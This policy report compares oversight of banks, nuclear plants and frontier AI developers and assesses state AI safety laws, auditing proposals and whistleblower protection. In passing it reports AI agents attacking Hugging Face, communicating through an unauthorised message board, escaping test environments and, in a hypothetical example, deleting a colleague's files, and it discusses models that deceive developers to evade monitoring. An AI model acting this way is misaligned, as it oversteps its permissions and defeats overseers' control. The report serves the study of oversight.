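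Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 despite having risk limits and supervisors. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Its own model had shown breaches of its interest rate risk limits on and off since 2017. In 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions so that the risk appeared smaller. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of that year.

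Supervisors had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. But the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not understood how serious the problems were and had been too slow to make the bank fix them. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervision had not kept up. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The next morning California used its power to close the bank, but by then it was too late to prevent the failure.

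Since 2016, Britain has made senior bank managers personally answerable. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can fine the person responsible if something goes wrong and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not use their accounts. Five years later, the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was prepared. The regulator was penalising a badly judged launch, though long after it happened.

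Regulators can also limit a bank's growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not requested. It lifted the cap only in June 2025, after the bank had repaired its management and controls. Such a cap slows a company without requiring regulators to prove that any particular loan or product is dangerous.

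Bank supervisors influence how much risk a bank accepts and how quickly it moves. They can ask whether a bank is ready for a new line of business, but they do not tell it which financial products to invent.

### Nuclear plants

Government sets the acceptable risk most explicitly in nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. A company needs a licence to build and run a reactor, and the people at the controls need personal licences.

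The licence also specifies in advance when the plant must stop. For example, if an emergency generator breaks down, the operator may have 72 hours to repair it before having to begin shutting down the reactor. Nobody has to prove that an accident is likely. These conditions are similar to the stopping conditions that ARI wants in AI developers' frameworks, except that the regulator has approved the plant's conditions and the operator cannot change them alone.

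The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at each plant, with free access to the site. It can order a shutdown for bad management. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff.

Even this power works only if the regulator is willing to use it. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could inspect it for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a liner less than a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost to the owner had influenced the delay,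 and that the agency had in effect demanded proof that the plant was dangerous, although the law required assurance that it was safe.

Nuclear regulation covers risk tolerance and pace, but only part of research direction. A company needs permission to build an experimental reactor, but can study any design on paper without it. An AI developer can do much of its most important research on computers it already owns, so licensing physical facilities would control less of AI research than of nuclear research.

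### How well the comparison fits AI

AI regulators would have much less to work with than these regulators do.

| Industry | Accident data | Standards | What inspectors can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | More than a million reports a year in the US, of very uneven quality | Established standards for design and quality management | Whether tests support the design |
| Aircraft | Flight recorders and independent accident investigations | Detailed rules built up over decades | Familiar equipment well, new software less well |
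| Banks | Regular financial reports and a long history of failures | Capital and liquidity requirements | Loans and accounts well, sudden loss of confidence poorly |
| Nuclear plants | Few severe accidents, but long records of equipment failures | Detailed conditions in each plant's licence | Equipment, maintenance and staff conduct |
| Frontier AI | A few serious incidents and new, incomplete reporting | No harmonised EU standard for general-purpose models | Security and procedures better than a model's future behaviour |

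The lack of accident data matters most for risk tolerance. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. A regulator could still require an AI developer to set a limit on risk, but the developer could choose assumptions that keep its estimates within that limit. Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed their model's assumptions even though bankers have measured interest rate risk for decades, and an AI developer has far more room to choose assumptions that suit it.

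Inspectors' lack of knowledge is a more practical problem. The FAA delegated so much to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew more, and AI regulators start with a larger disadvantage. Stationing a few officials at each developer would not help if they could not understand the experiments. But a government could concentrate its experts on the few frontier developers and charge the companies for them, as the British offshore regulator does. AI work also leaves detailed digital records, so an inspector could check when an alarm went off and who decided to continue. This is easier than estimating how dangerous the next model will be.

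Of the powers regulators hold in other industries, the powers to stop or slow work would transfer best to AI. A regulator could require a developer to stop a test if its monitoring fails, much as a reactor must shut down if it loses its backup generator. It could also bar a developer from expanding its use of automated AI research until it corrected known security failures, much as the Federal Reserve restricted Wells Fargo's growth. A regulator could use either power without a precise estimate of catastrophic risk, but it would need inspectors who can verify the facts and officials who will act without waiting for proof of disaster, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse.

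There are too few AI developers to repeat Bennear's comparison of thousands of factories. Regulators could instead count warning signs per thousand test runs, using events that are more common than disasters, such as escapes from test environments or alarms that staff ignore. If these became rarer after a new duty took effect, and stayed rare for longer than the six years in the pollution study, the duty would probably be working. The counts would have to come from logs that inspectors can check, because a company that reports fewer escapes may only have stopped looking for them.

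## Can disclosure and audits show outsiders what happens inside?

California's SB 53, the model for later laws in New York and Illinois, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. It does not give officials the legal access they need to check a developer's logs. Bills in Congress and in California would add outside auditors.

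### What the state laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* explains the law as a response to a dilemma. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but waiting may allow serious harm to happen before they act. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, and gives public bodies some means of checking that evidence.

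New York's RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York into line with California, according to IAPP. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the two laws' transparency requirements identical, though *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) points out that the laws still differ in other ways.

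| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that had over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same |
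| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Required |
| Outside audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315. AEI describes it and the other two laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

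Congress could still replace these state rules. The three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports.

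Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists other changes, including that companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments for internal models and that several types of incident became reportable only if they caused harm.

### A system that changes between January and March

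SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" in-house. The framework must also cover the danger that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

Second, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office receives the summary but not the test results behind it. *California SB 53* (2025) also exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot request them.

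Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A company could count the employees who use a model, the hours it runs or the systems it can change, and these measures may give different results. Ten thousand employees who use a chatbot to draft emails may create less risk than five researchers whose agents can start training runs overnight. Companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, so the riskiest internal use may involve very few people.

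The summaries leave out how a system changes after it is assessed. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes every day. Suppose a company assesses a coding agent on 10 January, concludes that it cannot complete a research project without help, and approves it for extensive use. Staff then retrain it every night. They let it edit the company's main code on 5 February and start training runs on 20 February. By mid-March it can carry out an experiment from start to finish. The company sends its summary on 31 March.

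| What happened | What California learns on 31 March |
|---|---|
| The company assessed the agent in January | The conclusion, in summary |
| Staff ran the tests behind that conclusion | Only what the company chooses to include |
| Staff retrained the agent every night | Nothing, unless the company made a new assessment |
| Staff gave the agent new permissions in February | Nothing, unless the company made a new assessment |
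| The agent became able to run experiments alone | Nothing, unless the company tested for this and assessed the risk |
| The agent deleted a colleague's files in February | Probably nothing, because nobody was hurt |

The company may not have broken any rule. If its framework promised a new assessment after any major change, skipping one would be a violation, but officials would have to know about the change to detect it. Officials in New York can learn from registration which companies to ask, but not which systems those companies run.

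A better rule would require a new assessment after specified changes, such as giving an agent new permissions. Computers record new permissions automatically, and lawyers can define them more easily than new capabilities. Under such a rule, the company in the example would have had to reassess its agent on 5 February and again on 20 February. More frequent summaries would not help much, since a company could describe the same January assessment every month.

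### The first year in California

Outsiders can judge only part of SB 53's first year. The frameworks are public, but the quarterly summaries are not, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual, anonymised report on incidents until 1 January 2027. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step, but argues that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

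The summer's events support that second concern. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. She adds that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports.

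The law is intended to give officials early warning, but it may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the attack may not count as a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. One category requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, but OpenAI could argue that this was not deception, or that it did not show a materially higher risk.

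Public documents did at least allow The Midas Project to make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, though no ruling has followed.

Confidential reports could be more useful if states shared them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York do this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use to exchange information. Officials could then notice if a company described the same system differently to different states, though they would still be comparing the company's own accounts.

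### Who chooses the auditor

In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). His office called them the country's first standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). The laws help create a market for auditors, but a month later Johnson (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026) still described mandatory audits as something California wanted.

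An audit's usefulness depends on the standard the auditor applies. An early version of California's SB 813, which the State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. Auditors would have used the minimum set to check whether a system met California law, and the advanced set to check whether it went substantially further. Under SB 53 alone, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own framework but would have no legal standard for judging whether the framework is good enough.

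The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would supply such a standard and require some companies to be audited. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and state attorneys general could request the reports. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Each developer would presumably choose and pay the verifier it retains.

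ARI would begin with government examiners, because it thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. ARI would let private verifiers take over some of the compliance checks, one area of risk at a time, once an official certified that enough qualified firms existed. Government would always judge for itself whether a framework was adequate. It would also keep doing some of the examinations in every area, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the private firms' work.

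California could go furthest if it passes AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. It would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Reportable incidents would include losses of control like those of the summer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. The strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so having no revenue would no longer exempt a developer.

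| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private verifier | Presumably the developer |
| ARI, first phase | Government staff | The government |
| ARI, second phase | Government staff and one private verifier for each area of risk | The developer chooses the private verifier |
| ARI, third phase | Two private verifiers for each area, with government still doing some examinations | The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other |
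| AB 1 | Evaluators stationed inside the company | The state |

### Who pays, and what the auditor can see

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and these factories reduced their pollution.

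The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much the payment method alone contributed. It suggests that licensing is not enough, since the auditors who had understated pollution were already officially approved. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. AB 1 would remove the company's choice, though Bauer-Kahan's summary leaves open who would pay the evaluators. If the state paid them from a levy on developers, taxpayers would not bear the cost and the evaluators would not depend on a client.

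Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI. A second engineer can probe the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two teams testing the same model can reach different conclusions if they use different prompts, tools or amounts of computing power. To catch careless auditors, a regulator would therefore have to preserve the exact version of the model and record how each team tested it.

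Auditors also need enough access to find things the company has not pointed out. For example, METR and Redwood Research could not judge OpenAI's decisions in May and June because OpenAI had limited their review to a week in July. A statute could prevent this by letting auditors decide which period, systems and records to examine, and by letting them speak to staff without a manager present.

ARI wants government teams to test models and continuously examine the companies that develop them, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a threshold and the developer has not responded, while examining the company can reveal that it never ran the tests it promised. In the coding agent example, an evaluator inside the company could see the new permissions on 5 February, but an auditor who visited once a year might not find them until long after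 the agent had begun training other models.

### Paperwork and trade secrets

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries may become a formality, with companies filing data that improves nobody's understanding. Brookings, another think tank, sees the summaries as a continuous feedback loop and prefers them to a single check. But feedback depends on someone responding, and SB 53 does not require officials to answer a summary or allow them to reject one.

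The summaries are also hard to compare. The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53's findings, but the law lets each company choose its own methods. A standard form would make empty filings easier to spot. Each company could be required to state how many internal models have permission to change production code, how many times a model left its test environment, and which tests the company has run since its last report. A company could still complete the form carelessly, but an auditor could check each answer against the logs.

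Developers have legitimate secrets to protect. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets from published documents, as well as details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the general nature of what they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Only someone who reads that version can tell whether the developer removed too much. An auditor with a duty of confidentiality could check this without revealing anything to competitors.

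Bringing in auditors, however, creates a risk that a developer's secrets will leak. An evaluator who has spent a year inside one developer would be valuable to its rivals, and an auditing firm's computers would attract spies. Having auditors work on the developer's own premises and computers would reduce the risk of spying. Waiting periods between jobs would reduce the risk of evaluators taking secrets to a rival, but would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

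### Captured auditors and the incentive not to look

Even an auditor that the company doesn't choose or pay may become too friendly with it. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and some will hope for a job there. Under American banking law, senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they supervised. California could apply a similar rule to embedded evaluators and move them between companies every few years, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

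As another protection, ARI's third phase would have two verifiers examine the same area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. If the developer's verifier kept finding fewer problems than the government's, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. Using two verifiers would double the demand for experts. ARI expects that the government could develop enough expertise but would struggle with the volume of work, so the government may have to rely partly on private firms.

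Reporting duties can also discourage a company from looking for risks. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. Written findings may also help a regulator or an injured person sue the company. Managers who suspect that a model can evade their monitoring might therefore prefer not to test whether it can.

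Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by making the assessment compulsory, as AB 1 would, and by having someone else run part of it. They can also treat prompt reports leniently. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA normally avoids a penalty. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to fine developers for near misses they report within a day, while keeping heavy fines for concealment. The promise would have to exclude deliberate and repeated violations, or a developer could report the same failure every month without fixing it.

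### Whether disclosure changes decisions

In other industries, disclosure has sometimes changed how companies behave. American water utilities must write yearly reports on contaminants and violations, and the larger ones must mail them to their customers. Bennear and another economist, Sheila Olmstead, studied utilities in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations at the larger utilities by 30–44%.

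Requiring companies to disclose information can change their behavior even if the information is already public. Since 2010, American stock market rules have required listed companies that own mines to include safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records online. Four accounting researchers compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not covered by the rule and found that injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked and not only how they reported injuries.

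Both duties put simple numbers in front of customers or investors, who could put pressure on the company. SB 53's quarterly summaries consist largely of the company's own judgements and go to an office that cannot reject them, so they are much less likely to change a decision about an internal model. Publishing the number of times models escaped their test environments would be closer to the mining rule, and a listed AI developer could include that number in its financial reports. Investors might care less about it than about growth, but insurers and business customers would have reason to ask about it.

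SB 53's public frameworks have had some influence, though not always in the direction the law's supporters wanted. For instance, the framework OpenAI published after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex left out the disputed safeguard. Publication may have made the company more careful about what it promised, but nothing in the dispute shows that publication delayed a release or restricted internal use. A company may also drop a risky plan because it would have to describe the plan later, but outsiders would rarely hear about that.

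For now, the state laws mostly produce records of decisions that companies have already made. AB 1 could affect the decisions themselves, because its evaluators would be present while a company was still making them, and the Office of Emergency Services could order the company to suspend a model's training, use or release. An evaluator's objection would have some influence even if management disagreed.

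If AB 1 passes, California officials will be able to compare a company's own summary of a three-month period with its embedded evaluators' account of the same period, and see how much the summary misses. If the evaluators regularly found models or permissions that the summaries left out, the state would have good evidence that self-reporting is not enough. To learn whether evaluators change decisions, officials could ask each company to write down its plan for a model before the evaluators give their opinion, then compare the plan with what the company did.

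## What whistleblowers can and cannot bring to light

No law yet places evaluators inside a frontier developer, so outsiders often learn of an internal decision only if an employee tells them. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers add that OpenAI left the warnings out of its August reply to their earlier questions.

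Whistleblower law often does not cover a warning like this one. California's general statute applies to every industry, but it protects only employees who report a violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A company that tests a model with weak monitoring, cuts its safety research or brings forward a launch may not be breaking any law.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

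In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July, The Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint alleging that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegal. Senators then asked the company whether such agreements had kept staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

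In June, between these two reports, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let them go public if those channels failed. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) presented the letter as an appeal to the whole industry.

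OpenAI later set up an anonymous hotline and published its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the other six companies it assessed had published theirs in full.

### The protections now in force

SB 53 gives "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, more protection than California's general whistleblower statute. It protects them when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Other employees are protected only if they report violations, but SB 53 created new violations for them to report, such as a developer ignoring its own safety framework or misleading the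 public about catastrophic risk.

Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee may report only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, or covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI warns that even members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority".

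Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever makes a report gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except any who are accused in them. Directors therefore get some information that management did not write. The company may still be able to guess who sent a report if few people know the facts in it, and the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the sender.

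California's AI law leaves considerable gaps in its protection of whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Contractors have none, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. If a covered employee expects an accident to kill 49 people and injure nobody else, the risk falls below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a developer with $500 million in revenue. The employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, because a court can award damages and legal fees and can block a dismissal while the case continues.

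The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people besides current employees, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Breaches include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without formally violating it, which could help an employee whose company follows its procedures while ignoring a known danger. Staff can report directly to an authority, and they can go to the press in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

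The AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a model developer can use it to report in any official EU language, and they can stay anonymous even when answering follow-up questions. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco could use it too, but the EU whistleblower directive would probably not protect them from dismissal, because it works through the national law of EU countries.

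New York's RAISE Act originally protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the March 2026 amendment removed that section. The amendment removed less protection than it appears to, because New York's general whistleblower law already protects contractors and covers reports of lawful conduct that endangers public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. The general law is broader than SB 53 in this respect.

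Illinois will add confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, whereas California lets employees sue for retaliation.

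### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Obernolte and Lieu introduced it in the House. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI. It would also protect those who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or that lax security could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

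People could make these reports inside the company, to regulators or to Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The court could order the company to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages. Employment contracts could not waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill, like the other pending federal bills, lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

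| | Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Authorities they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities |
| EU directive | Nobody, unless the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | National authorities, the AI Office |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Public bodies |
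| Federal bill | Employees, former employees and contractors | Regulators, the Attorney General, Congress |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 a news article described Astra's design as improving performance but making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, security staff called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and had disappearing messages switched on. OpenAI dismissed all three employees on 1 October.

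OpenAI suspected the AI safety researchers it fired of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt. Publicly, it said only that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026)) and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and that the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his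 job.

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee may share something he considers harmless and still break a broad confidentiality policy. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for sharing a brainstorming document with three outsiders. The blog post *OpenAI #8* relays his account that he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about the company's poor security.

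The main official response to the October dismissals so far has come from Congress. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI a letter asking it to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three people dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer such a letter.

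### What a court would have to decide

Under SB 53, the researchers' contacts with METR and Greenblatt would probably not count as protected disclosures, whatever they discussed, because neither is on the list of permitted recipients. Even if Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for doing his job, that alone would not make the dismissal whistleblower retaliation. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.

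The researchers' stronger argument would concern what they said inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reports that they had campaigned there to keep AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. SB 53 would protect those complaints if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe that the complaints revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The researchers would then have to show that the complaints probably contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would have to meet a much higher standard, showing by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

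The messages would therefore matter more than the rights and wrongs of Astra's design. If OpenAI could show that the three had sent details of the design to outsiders, it would probably win. Its case would be weaker if it could prove only that messages had disappeared, or if it had tolerated similar chats between other employees and outsiders.

Existing federal law gives the three little protection. Securities law protects people who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but neither side has described such a report. Grassley's bill would make internal complaints easier to defend because it has no 50-casualty threshold, but it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators either. Lawmakers who want employees to speak freely to METR would have to add approved evaluators to the list of those who can receive protected disclosures.

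The two employees who warned about monitoring told executives, as SB 53 allows, but for the law to protect them they would also have needed reason to foresee a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that even the attack that followed fell outside the law. The employees would have been safer if OpenAI's official framework had promised the missing monitoring, because breaking that promise would have been a violation that any employee could report. A developer that makes its framework vaguer therefore also reduces what its staff can safely report.

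### Retaliation, rewards and tips in other fields

Economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties. This figure probably overstates the risk of making an ordinary complaint, since these were major scandals and the study could not count people whose employers quietly fixed the problem.

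Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government up to 30% of the money the government recovers, which is especially relevant to healthcare companies that bill public insurance. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14% of the others. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, and paid out about $255 million in the 2024 financial year.

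Tips are also valuable to companies. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of 1,921 fraud cases, tips uncovered 43%, about three times as many as internal audit, and roughly half of the tips came from employees. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined internal hotlines at more than a thousand American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be because better-run companies attract more reports, but the result gives managers little reason to fear receiving many of them.

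Rewards would be harder to design for AI. A whistleblower promised a share of the penalty would get nothing for reporting a dangerous decision that is legal. Even for a violation of SB 53, 30% of the maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. Legislators could offer a fixed payment for information that leads a regulator to order a correction, but they would first have to give a regulator that power.

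### Leaks and security

Developers have good reason to control what their staff share. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A rival or a foreign government could pose as a safety group, and disappearing messages make it hard for a company to find out what information has leaked.

Much of what a whistleblower needs to report contains no valuable secret. For example, a regulator can learn that staff switched off an alarm without seeing any code. Astra's design is a harder case, because the feature that reportedly makes its reasoning less visible is both a safety concern and a trade secret. Under SB 53, such information goes to officials rather than the public. Federal trade secret law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation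 of law.

Strict secrecy also weakens oversight. A company that fears leaks may tell fewer employees about its riskiest projects. Fewer people can then object, and any anonymous report is easier to trace.

### What an employee could reveal about each decision

Whistleblowers can probably reveal most about risk tolerance, because developers write down their tests and thresholds. An employee could show that managers had seen a bad result before they loosened a limit, or had skipped a safeguard that the framework required. In California, an employee who disclosed the skipped safeguard would have strong protection, but one who disclosed the bad result might have none if the company was free to change the limit and described the change honestly.

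An employee could disclose that a launch date had determined how long the tests lasted, as the executives' reply to the two OpenAI employees suggests. Casar also asks OpenAI in the letter to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight exists. Staff would be among the first to know if the company quietly resumed work on them.

Employees who report concerns about research direction have the least protection, because almost no law governs it. OpenAI publicly promised one team a fifth of its computing power, then dissolved the team. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much. SB 53 could now protect an employee who reported such a shortfall, if the promise amounted to a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk. An employee who only thought the company was automating its research too quickly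 would need evidence of a specific danger to be protected.

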